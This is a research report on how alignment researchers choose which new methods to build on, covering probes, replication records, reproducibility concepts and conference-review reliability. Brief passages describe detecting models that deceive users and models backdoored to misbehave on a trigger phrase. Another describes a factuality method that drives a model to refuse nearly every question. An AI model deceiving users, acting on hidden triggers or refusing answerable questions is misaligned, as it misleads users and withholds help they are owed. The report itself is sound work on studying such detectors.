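# How alignment researchers should choose which new methods to build on

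## What does it mean to choose a method well?

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they don't. Much of this work is inventing and testing methods for training a model, inspecting what it computes, or monitoring it once people are using it. Researchers often have to commit months to a method before anyone knows whether it works.

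Suppose a researcher has six months for a project, and a paper published last month describes a new way to detect when a language model is deceiving its users. The results on two models look good, but nobody outside the group that developed the method has tried it. The researcher can build on the new method or stay with an older technique whose faults are familiar.

In practice, people settle such questions largely by judgement, which the field calls "research taste". The AI Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* page defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive work. In a 2024 interview, Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez described a routine of spending about a day on quick experiments, writing them up, sharing the document with colleagues and using their reactions to decide whether to continue. A reader objected that projects chosen because they were easy and widely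 discussed would get published but change very little, since someone else would have done similar work anyway. Perez also thought that a purely experiment-led approach would suit junior researchers less well unless they had a mentor. Part of this dispute is the factual question of how well the features that make a project look good at the start predict how it turns out.

### Activations, probes, steering vectors and baselines

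Many of these methods use a language model's internal computations. When a model reads text, it turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes that list at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Training gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum is high for attack prompts and low for harmless ones. The probe flags a prompt when w·x + b exceeds a chosen threshold, where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

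A steering vector changes activations instead of reading them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describe a popular recipe. The researcher runs the model on examples of a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, averages the activations h at one layer for each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | wanted) − mean(h | unwanted)

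As the model generates an answer, the researcher's code adds αv to the activation h, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. According to the survey, a vector found on one model or task may fail on another, and successful steering does not show how the model produces the behaviour.

A baseline is a simpler method that researchers compare a new one against. For a deception detector, the baseline might be a second language model that classifies a conversation as deceptive or honest from its text, without access to activations. A detector that is right 90% of the time is not an improvement if the second model is equally accurate and costs the same to run.

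### Using, improving and relying on a method

"Building on" a method can mean using it as a tool in other work, doing research to improve it, or relying on it in a claim that a system is safe. These are separate decisions that need different evidence. Researchers have faced all three with linear probes.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted a tool that would catch prompts asking Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They needed to know whether probes did this as well as a suitably prompted language model, and at what cost. Their best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at a tiny fraction of the cost. A combination in which the probe handled the clear cases and passed doubtful ones to Flash did better than Flash alone for roughly one fiftieth of the inference cost, though the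 error bars were wide. Performance and cost are most of what matters to a tool user, provided that the test data resemble the real traffic. In this case they did not at first, and probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

The same failure makes probes attractive to someone who wants to improve them. Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage, so the team built probes that take the highest score instead, and these worked better on long prompts. Someone choosing a method to improve needs signs that its faults have causes they can work on, and that removing those faults would matter to somebody. Good results from the method as it stands are less important.

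A method must meet the highest standard when a safety claim relies on it. Developers can set out such a claim in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), drawing on older practice in safety-critical engineering, describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The evidence required grows with the stakes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points to the massive increase in rigour needed to get from everyday reliability to the reliability that aviation achieves.

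Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet properly measure the reliability of a detector like the one in the opening example, because doing so requires examples that are known to be deceptive or honest. A model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears may be deceiving people strategically, or it may have learned something closer to a reflex. A model told to play a dishonest character may simply be following instructions. Because the labels are in doubt, a high score on such examples is weak evidence that the detector would catch a model that really does set out to deceive.

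Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that paper and heads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also told the 80,000 Hours podcast about becoming "a big convert to probes", and called them simple, boring and effective. The two positions are compatible, because a probe can be worth using as one of several safeguards long before it could support a safety claim on its own.

### Why an unproven method can be worth work

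The philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew a related distinction in 1977, between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it, which a scientist can do without believing it. The distinction addresses the problem of innovation, which Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise*. New theories nearly always have less support than established ones, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could gain the support it needs.

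Laudan set a different standard for each attitude. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* summarizes his view, scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. John Dalton's atomic theory is the standard illustration. Its rival, which held that each element bonds more readily with certain others, had a century of support and explained many reactions. Dalton's theory had serious difficulties, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, which gave chemists an active programme of measurements.

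A method can also merit acceptance but not further pursuit, if it is perfectly dependable but leaves a researcher nothing to do except use it. Fischer repeats the philosopher Thomas Nickles's contrast between David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, which solved an old problem and ended a line of research, and James Watson and Francis Crick's structure of DNA, which also solved an old problem but opened a new field.

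The rule "pursue what is progressing fastest" doesn't help researchers choose among new methods. A method published last month has no rate of progress, and will have one only if somebody works on it. Fischer adds that a past rate may not continue, and that how fast a field appears to be progressing depends on the period one looks at. Particle physics, for example, seems to have slowed since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 but looks very successful over a longer period. There is also no agreed way to count solved problems.

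Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, replace the rule with a cost-benefit judgement. A researcher weighs what a project might yield, and how likely it is to yield it, against the time, effort and money it will take. On this view, a low chance of success does not rule a project out. A one-in-five chance of a much better deception detector could well justify six months of work, though those odds would be no basis for assuring anyone that a system is honest.

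The time and resources a method takes depend on who is choosing it. The 2023 list *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* includes the data and computing power a project needs, how long it would take and how easy it would be to abandon. The field may therefore benefit from somebody testing a method that a researcher without the skills or hardware should leave alone.

Relying on a method in a safety claim is close to what Laudan calls acceptance, and working to improve the method is what he calls pursuit. Using it as a tool falls between the two. Fischer counts using a theory in other research as a kind of pursuit, but a faulty tool introduces errors into every result that depends on it, so the user needs more than a sign that the method is promising.

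### Durable usefulness

In this report, choosing a method well means choosing one with durable usefulness, meaning that some years after publication it still does a job better than simpler alternatives, for people other than its authors and on newer models. Linear probes, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2016, are a good example. A decade later, Google was using descendants of them to screen prompts to Gemini.

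Citations are weak evidence that a method is worth building on, because researchers also cite methods to criticise them or to show that they know about them. Wide use is better evidence, but habit and convenience can keep a method in use even if it would lose a fair comparison. After the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, many researchers studied pictures of its attention, meaning the weight it gives to the other words in a text as it processes each word. Barez and colleagues recount the dispute that followed over whether attention was enough to explain what a model does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) fails attention-based explanations on all three of its criteria, which are falsifiability, reproducibility and the ability to predict behaviour. It gives probing a clear pass on reproducibility and a "maybe" on the other two.

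Reproducibility needs care, because the word has several meanings. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which reports on a programme of 865 researchers in the social and behavioural sciences, separates three ideas:

- Reproducibility means getting the reported finding again from the same data and the same analysis.
- Robustness means getting a consistent finding when the same data go through other reasonable analyses.
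- Replicability means getting a consistent finding when the same question is put to new data.

The programme found that its measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related, so a finding that passes one test may well fail another.

Machine learning researchers use the word "reproducible" more loosely. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers and sorted the work described by that word and its near-synonyms into eight topics. "Reproducing" a result may mean running the original code or writing new code from the paper's description, which takes much more work and which Raff and colleagues class as replication. A claim that someone has reproduced a method is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose code they ran.

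Reproducing a paper's results exactly can still leave it unclear whether its method is useful. Raff and colleagues describe an example from metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two items are. Papers that proposed new techniques had also changed other things, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training), but hadn't made those changes to the older baselines. This made the gains from the new techniques look larger than they were. Someone could have rerun the experiments and got the same numbers without learning how much the techniques themselves helped.

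A result can also be reproducible without being robust. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined circuit discovery, which looks for the part of a network responsible for a given behaviour. Mahale applied one software library to one task in GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, and varied the settings, using only options from a published implementation. 73% of pairs of settings produced conflicting statements about how the model worked. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers. An outsider who copied one team's settings would probably confirm that team's answer. The study covers only one task in one model, so it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

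### How much a signal is worth

It takes years to learn whether a method stays useful, but researchers have to choose now, so they rely on signals they can already see. Five are commonly taken as evidence of later usefulness. Publication in a prestigious venue suggests that expert reviewers found the work sound. An elegant method may be simple because it captures something real about how models work. More people can test and keep using a method that takes little compute to run. Authors who answer questions can supply details that the paper leaves out. When outsiders reproduce a result, they rule out some of the ways it could be mistaken.

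All of these sound reasonable. What a signal is worth, however, depends on how much more often it appears among methods that last than among methods that do not. This is its likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what to do with it:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new methods last, and that a certain signal appears in 60% of the lasting methods and 50% of the others, a ratio of 1.2. Then 12 lasting methods and 40 others show the signal, so a method that shows it has a 12 in 52 chance of lasting, or about 23%. A researcher who insisted on this signal would do barely better than one who picked at random, who would have a 20% chance.

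If the signal instead appears in only 15% of the methods that do not last, it is four times as common among methods that last. Seeing it then raises the odds that a method will last to 1 to 1, which raises the probability from 20% to 50%. The absence of this stronger signal lowers the probability to about 11%, whereas the absence of the weak one lowers it only to about 17%.

Several weak signals can add up, but only if they are independent of one another both among methods that last and among methods that do not. Five such signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a 20% chance that a method lasts to about 38%. Real signals tend to be correlated. A paper from a famous laboratory may get into a prestigious venue more easily and also attract more attempts to reproduce it, so multiplying the ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

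Using the likelihood ratio also helps researchers avoid the common mistake of judging a signal only by the methods that succeeded. Someone who notices that most celebrated methods were elegant has found the 60% in the example but doesn't know whether the other figure is 50% or 15%. To learn whether a signal's ratio is well above 1, one also has to know how often the signal appeared among methods that people tried and gave up.

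## What does a replication record show?

A method is unlikely to last if only its authors can get it to work. In the largest test of this in machine learning, Edward Raff, working alone, tried to implement the methods in 255 papers between 2012 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports success with 162 of them, or 63.5%.

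### 255 papers and 26 features

Raff counted a paper as reproduced if newly written code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Speed-ups only had to be of the same order of magnitude, so a method reported to be 700 times faster passed if Raff's version was 300 times faster. If a paper ranked its method against others, about 90% of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

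Raff left out papers by friends and colleagues, and any paper whose code Raff had seen before replicating it. The second rule probably inflates the success rate, because readers are most likely to look at the original code when a paper is difficult to replicate.

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested each for a link with success. Ten had one at the usual 5% threshold:

- readability
- the difficulty of the algorithm
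- the paper's topic
- its balance of theory and experiment
- pseudocode, an informal outline of the program
- stated hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training
- the computing power needed
- equations per page
- tables per page
- whether the authors replied to email

The other 16 showed no clear link to replication. They were the year of publication, the year of Raff's first attempt, the venue and the type of venue; whether the paper had released code, a statement of the hardware used, an appendix or a toy example, and whether it looked intimidating; and the numbers of proofs, authors, pages, references, graphs, explanatory diagrams and other figures.

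| Feature | Papers reproduced, out of those attempted |
|---|---|
| Readings needed | one: 45 of 45; two or three: 70 of 78; four or five: 33 of 57; six or more: 14 of 75 |
| Hyperparameters stated | yes: 138 of 192; partly: 3 of 8; no: 21 of 55 |
| Computing power needed | desktop: 135 of 213; consumer graphics card: 24 of 29; server: 3 of 3; cluster: 0 of 10 |
| Emphasis | experiment: 66 of 80; both: 65 of 91; theory: 31 of 84 |
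| Length of program | up to 500 lines: 82 of 103; 500 to 1,500: 50 of 88; longer: 30 of 64 |
| Pseudocode | none: 58 of 79; terse steps: 23 of 57; fuller outline: 67 of 102; close to real code: 14 of 17 |
| Authors' code released | yes: 92 of 136; no: 70 of 119 |
| Type of venue | journal: 57 of 88; conference: 90 of 148 |
| Authors replied to email | yes: 22 of 26; no: 1 of 24 |

Readability had the strongest link to successful replication, but Raff measured it by counting the readings it took before the implementation seemed complete. That count partly reflects how the attempt went, so researchers can't know it when choosing a method. Papers that looked intimidating were replicated about as often as the rest, so a first glance can't replace the count.

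Stated hyperparameters are easier to check. They appeared in 85% of the papers that Raff reproduced and 58% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. For released code the ratio is 1.2, the same as for the weak signal in the invented example above, and chance could easily account for it. Raff never ran the code, so this result suggests only that authors who release code don't write much more complete papers than authors who don't.

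Papers with more equations per page failed to replicate more often. Raff considered two explanations, that equations make a paper harder to read and that they accompany harder algorithms, and the data supported only the first. Papers that needed only one reading averaged 2.25 equations a page, against 3.6 to 3.9 for the rest. The link between equations and failure is less certain than most of the others, because with 26 tests at the 5% threshold, one or two can be expected to pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the usual remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, and neither the result for equations nor the one for tables would remain significant under it.

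The number of proofs made no clear difference, but papers that Raff classed as theoretical were replicated far less often than experimental ones. All the papers, including the theoretical ones, proposed and tested an algorithm. Raff concluded that theory has to come with attention to how the method runs in practice.

Raff failed to reproduce all ten papers that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. The software for spreading work across many machines may have been too immature, or the papers may have left out how the authors connected their machines and scheduled work on them. Raff had no data to decide between these explanations.

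For 50 papers, Raff also emailed the authors. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and only one of the 24 whose authors did not. A reply has a likelihood ratio of about 6.5, much higher than anything else in the table that an outsider could check without attempting the work. These 50 papers were atypical, since Raff reproduced 46% of them and 68% of the rest, presumably because people write to authors when they are stuck. The replies may not have caused the successes, because authors who answer email may also write more careful papers.

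These results reflect one person's skills and interests. Raff picked many of the papers for a personal software library, and some described popular algorithms that lecture notes also explained. Raff reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning and none of the six on Bayesian methods, but warned against generalising from these figures because Raff had no special expertise in some of the topics. The papers also date from 2017 or earlier, before large language models.

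A failure may only mean that the attempt is unfinished. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years of intermittent work. In a follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2021), Raff found start and end dates for 90 of the reproduced papers. The median time was 54 days and the mean was 219, so most went quickly and a minority took months or years. A researcher with six months to spend risks choosing a paper that takes longer than that to reproduce.

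The follow-up treated the failures as papers that nobody had reproduced yet, and used a statistical model that included many features at once. Readability and pseudocode were still associated with how long reproduction took, but stated hyperparameters, equations and tables no longer were. Raff cautions that the significance tests in this model are only approximate.

### Running the authors' code

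Most people who want to build on a method will start from the authors' code if they can get it. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) did the same in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They took the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't obtain. They spent at most 40 hours trying to replicate each of the remaining 22 and, unlike Raff, did not contact the authors.

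The team fully reproduced six papers, partly reproduced five, and failed to reproduce six. Its attempts on another five gave no result. It counted a reproduction as "full" if the results agreed in the experiments it finished, but it finished every experiment for only three papers.

Where both code and data were available, the team succeeded at least partly with six of seven papers (86%). With data alone, it succeeded with five of 15 (33%). The size of the gap is very uncertain, because if one more of the seven had failed, the rate would have been 71% instead of 86%. Still, it makes sense that code helped people who could run it, even though it didn't help Raff. Even incomplete or badly documented code was useful, because the team could use it to settle questions that the article left open.

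Poorly described data was a bigger obstacle to replication. In five studies the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and in four the paper did not explain how the data was divided between training and testing. The team reproduced none of these studies.

Gundersen and colleagues think Raff's 63.5% replication rate is probably too high for machine learning as a whole, because the papers Raff tried to replicate leaned towards statistical methods and Raff gained experience along the way. Their own sample of highly cited papers may also be more reproducible than average. Whether citations are a useful signal needs separate examination.

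### Does the method help in someone else's system?

Confirming a paper's result doesn't show that the method will help with different code, models or tasks. The closest test of that was on transformers. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 proposed improvements in one codebase. They trained a model with each one, roughly matching the size or computation of a nearly standard transformer with 223 million parameters. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and compared the models on predicting text, understanding language, summarising, answering questions and translating.

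Most of the modifications did not meaningfully improve results, although the original papers had reported gains. Those that helped tended to be of three kinds. Some were small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple formula a network applies to intermediate results). Others made the model larger or slower. The rest had been invented in the same codebase the team was using.

That last group suggests a method can depend on undocumented details of the software around it. But the team could also have made mistakes, so it checked several other explanations. Its baseline scored about as well as published models of similar size, which made a faulty codebase unlikely. It also asked the creators of 12 techniques to review the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

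Narang and colleagues also looked at whether fixed hyperparameters had put the new methods at a disadvantage. They tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best still predicted text less well than the ordinary transformer. One case study can't rule out that some of the other methods would have succeeded with tuning. They argue that a useful improvement shouldn't need much tuning. That is a reasonable demand from someone who wants a tool, but a harsh one for a method in its first version.

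Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They compared 19 mostly newer modifications with a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters, judging the models by average accuracy on 12 tests. They trained the baseline with three different random seeds to measure how much scores varied by chance. After a Bonferroni correction, two modifications were better than the baseline and five were worse. One of the two better modifications then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three seeds. The other, Softpick, had raised average accuracy at the smaller size from 48.3% to 49.2%.

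One modification, Sigmoid Attention, had an error only 2.4% higher than the baseline when predicting held-out text, but scored 16 percentage points lower on the tests. Anyone who had looked only at prediction error, the usual measure during training, would have thought the change nearly harmless.

Zhao and colleagues chose the modifications by hand and did not tune them individually, so the results don't give a success rate for new methods in general. Architecture changes are also tested against a baseline that many people have spent years improving. Even so, the 20% starting chance in the earlier invented example may be too high for methods tested against such a strong baseline. Some of the small changes lasted. SwiGLU, an activation function that helped in the 2021 comparison, was part of the 2026 baseline.

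### What carries over from social science

SCORE, the social and behavioural science programme described earlier, put the same papers through several kinds of check on a large scale, which no project in machine learning has done. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its replication arm, which tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant effect in the original direction, 49% of the papers replicated. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Across 13 ways of defining success, the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

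Other SCORE teams tried to reanalyse the original data, but could obtain it for only 24% of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science. When they repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, they got at least approximately the same result for 74% of them. The rate was 91% when the authors had shared their data and code, and 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. For another 100 papers, independent analysts chose for themselves how to analyse the same data. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses, but came close to the original effect size in only 34%.

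*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports weak correlations between the three kinds of check, of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because a paper's success in the reproducibility test affected whether the programme chose it for the robustness test. Economics had nearly the highest rate of reproducibility (70%) and the lowest rate of replicability (43%), while education had the lowest reproducibility (25%) and the highest replicability (63%). The correlations with other indicators of credibility were also weak, with a median strength of 0.08.

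There is no reason to expect the 49% figure to hold in machine learning. A social scientist who repeats a study usually needs new people, who may differ from the original participants or be too few to show a small effect. Machine learning researchers can often rerun an experiment on thousands of test questions. Their results are more likely to change because of differences in code, tuning or the choice of model.

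The weak correlations are more likely to carry over to machine learning, because each check catches a different kind of mistake there too. Sharing code and data helps in both fields. The shrinkage probably carries over as well. SCORE replicated only positive results, and results selected for being positive tend to overstate the effect. The same selection occurs when a machine learning team tries several versions of a method and publishes the best.

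### The record in alignment

There is little direct evidence about replication in alignment research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten papers as a pilot for a larger study. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about attempts to provoke bad behaviour and other safety evaluations, two about models' internal workings, and one about robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim.

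With a sample of ten, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 27.8%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. That is too weak to support Navaie's conclusion that independent verification can't be common in the field. The interval also covers only sampling error, and one person did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second coder would agree. Any new paper would struggle to meet this standard, because outsiders usually can't test a claim before its authors publish it. Verification may come later and in other papers, as happened with sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting activations that is discussed in its own section below. The pilot does show that researchers shouldn't expect to find outside confirmation in a new alignment paper.

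In a more informative study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues re-ran five methods that train language models to make fewer false statements. They first tried to follow each original set-up, and none of the five reproduced in full.

| Method, and what it rewards | What held up | What did not | Main departure from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
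| FLAME: answers in which evidence supports more of the claims | Factual score on biographies: 54.2, above the published 47.9 | The claim that helpfulness doesn't suffer: judges preferred its answers to a conventionally trained model's 37.7% of the time, against a published 51.2% | Substitutes for unreleased reward models and a retired judge model |
| FactAlign: answers and sentences that pass a factuality check | The authors' released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points | A newly trained model lost 2.6 points | No general-purpose data in the training mix |
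| KnowRL: correct answers, and declining over answering wrongly | The released model's score rose from 2.0 to 5.7 (published: 1.9 to 4.6) | Training with the released settings led to almost total refusal | Only 150 steps of reward-based training |
| FactGRPO: detailed answers with well-supported claims | Little: the supported share of claims rose by 1 to 3 points (published: about 20) | Answers became less detailed instead of more | About a tenth of the published training |
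| FAITH: answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Gains on two of four datasets, averaging 0.3 points over all four (published: 1.2) | The model almost never declined to answer | Less training, and no final fact-checking step |

The released FactAlign model shows that its authors produced a better model, but not that their recipe will produce another one, which is what somebody building on the method needs to know. The failed retraining is weak evidence against the recipe, because the original paper also reported a small loss without the general-purpose data. The FactGRPO run is little evidence about the full method, as Amatya and colleagues acknowledge.

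The team then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of the five methods and compared the results on four sets of questions. No method substantially improved on the original model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points with FAITH and about 18 with FactGRPO, and stayed within two points of the original model's with the other three.

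Two gains were statistically significant. One was a gain of 0.017, on a scale from 0 to 1, in FactGRPO's biographies. The other came from FAITH, which answered requests for biographies in about three words, so its answers contained very little that could be wrong.

These comparisons used one fairly small model and less training than the original papers, so they don't prove that the methods can't work. But a researcher who had chosen any of the five for its published gain would have seen little improvement on this model.

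### When a replicated result is useless

KnowRL's headline result reproduced, but the KnowRL model gave fewer correct answers than the starting model. The score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model tries to answer. Out of 500 questions, the starting model attempted about 449 and got nine right, which is 2.0%. The KnowRL model attempted about 35 and got two right, which is 5.7%.

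The reward explains why this can happen. During training the model receives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If its chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Declining scores higher than answering when 3p − 1 is less than 1, or when p is below two thirds, so the model does best on questions this hard by almost never answering.

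With KnowRL, wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33, which is an improvement for users who would rather have no answer than a false one. But a model that always declined to answer would make no mistakes and would need no new training method. To show that KnowRL is useful, its developers would have to show that it is good at picking which questions to answer.

A replicated gain can also disappear when the baselines are stronger. Raff cites a 2019 study by Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, who tried to reproduce 18 papers on neural networks for recommending products or films. They reproduced seven with reasonable effort, then found that simpler methods, once properly tuned, could beat six of them. As in the metric learning example, the original baselines had been weak.

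### When a replication fails

Replicators make mistakes too, and they often work from incomplete instructions. Raff did not keep records of why attempts failed, but remembered unclear notation, missing steps, formulas left for the reader to derive, and small unstated settings that made a large difference. Raff rarely suspected that a paper's results were false.

A failed replication can easily mislead. When Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions in each of the first four training runs. Two of those runs used the settings in the released code, where the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model, was ten times the one in the paper. The other two used the paper's settings but skipped its preliminary training stage. The fifth run combined the paper's learning rate with the preliminary stage, and refusals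 stayed at about 0.2%. If the team had stopped after four runs, it would have reported that the method collapses. The team also left part of the reward out of its first FactGRPO run and had to retrain that model, but the correction made almost no difference.

A failed replication is more convincing if the replicators first matched a known result with their baseline, had the original authors check the replication code, and tried more than one reasonable configuration. Narang and colleagues did all three, though they tried multiple configurations for only one method. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups of authors about discrepancies between the papers and the released materials, but only the FAITH group replied before the replication was published.

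Even a flawless replication may not settle whether a finding holds. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) examined the methods SCORE used to decide whether findings had replicated, and concluded that one original study and one replication, at typical sample sizes, often contain too little information for a firm verdict. When the researchers combined each original result with its replication, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the method, although the combined effects were much closer in size to the replications than to the originals. Some of the "failed" replications were therefore compatible with a real but smaller effect.

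Machine learning researchers can learn more about a method by training it several times with different random seeds, if they have enough computing time. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once in their common comparison, so they couldn't tell how much luck affected their results.

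## Do venue prestige and citations pick out lasting work?

Few new methods come with an outside replication, so researchers often rely on acceptance by a selective conference and a high citation count instead. Raff saw no clear link between a paper's venue and successful replication. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious conferences in machine learning, has twice tested its own selection of papers more directly.

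### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. In 2014, its programme chairs sent about 10% of that year's submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version that new chairs ran in 2021.

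| Measure | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Different decisions expected if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

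The committees did better than chance, but a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In 2014, that share could plausibly have been anywhere from 38% to 62%, because each committee accepted only about 44 papers. In 2021, authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing their first reviews, and the disagreement rate for that year counts these papers as agreement. Excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%.

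In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted was about 3.3 times as likely to be accepted by the other committee as a paper that the first had rejected. That ratio measures how well one committee's decisions predict the other's, and both could be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if they both accepted the papers with the most references.

Some of the disagreement was about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. In 24 cases, though, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

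Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. Their model splits each review score into three parts:

score = quality all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own view of this paper

After adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was, about half of the remaining variation in scores was personal opinion. Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel some of that, and on this model the two committees' averages should correlate at about 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper, which brings their scores closer to each other but not to the other committee's.

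Conferences also select a few papers for talks, which readers may take as a further sign of quality. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That was just 8% better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices.

Feilian Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counts these as the only two direct measurements. Huang used public review scores from ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, to estimate how much scores depended on the paper and how much on the reviewer, then simulated pairs of committees. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend from 2017 to 2025. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the same method underestimated disagreement at NeurIPS 2021, giving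 21.9% when the real figure was 26.6%.

Reviewing has also changed since 2021. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers who had submitted them broke rules on language models they had agreed to follow. If many reviewers consult the same few models, committees may start to agree more often without becoming more accurate.

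### Do review scores predict influence?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often its submissions had been cited. They used the logarithm of citations so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

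Part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.22 is due to range restriction. A correlation shrinks when a sample covers only a narrow range of one variable, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores. Similarly, exam marks may predict university grades well across all applicants but badly among admitted students, because they all had high marks.

The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, that NeurIPS accepted exactly the top quarter, and that scores and citations have the same underlying relationship throughout. Then

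r / √(1 − r²) = u × R / √(1 − R²)

where R is the correlation among all submissions, r is the correlation within one group, and u is the spread of scores in that group relative to the spread among all submissions. For the bottom three quarters u is about 0.73, and for the top quarter it is about 0.49. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted ones. Range restriction therefore explains the fall from 0.22 to about 0.15. The rest of the fall, to 0.05, may be partly chance, since the standard error is also about 0.05.

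If the overall correlation were 0.3, acceptance would be a modest signal. Under the same assumptions, NeurIPS would have accepted about 40% of the papers that ended up in the most cited fifth and 21% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Acceptance would then raise a paper's chance of reaching the top fifth from 20% to about 32%. This probably overstates the signal, because it does not account for the weaker correlation among accepted papers, and because the better-scoring rejects may have gone on to better-known venues, where papers get more citations because of the venue itself.

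Reviewers seem to be judging something other than what later attracts citations, because inconsistent reviewing alone is not enough to explain such low correlations. If two committees' scores correlate at 0.55, one committee's scores could still correlate with a later outcome at up to 0.74, the square root of 0.55.

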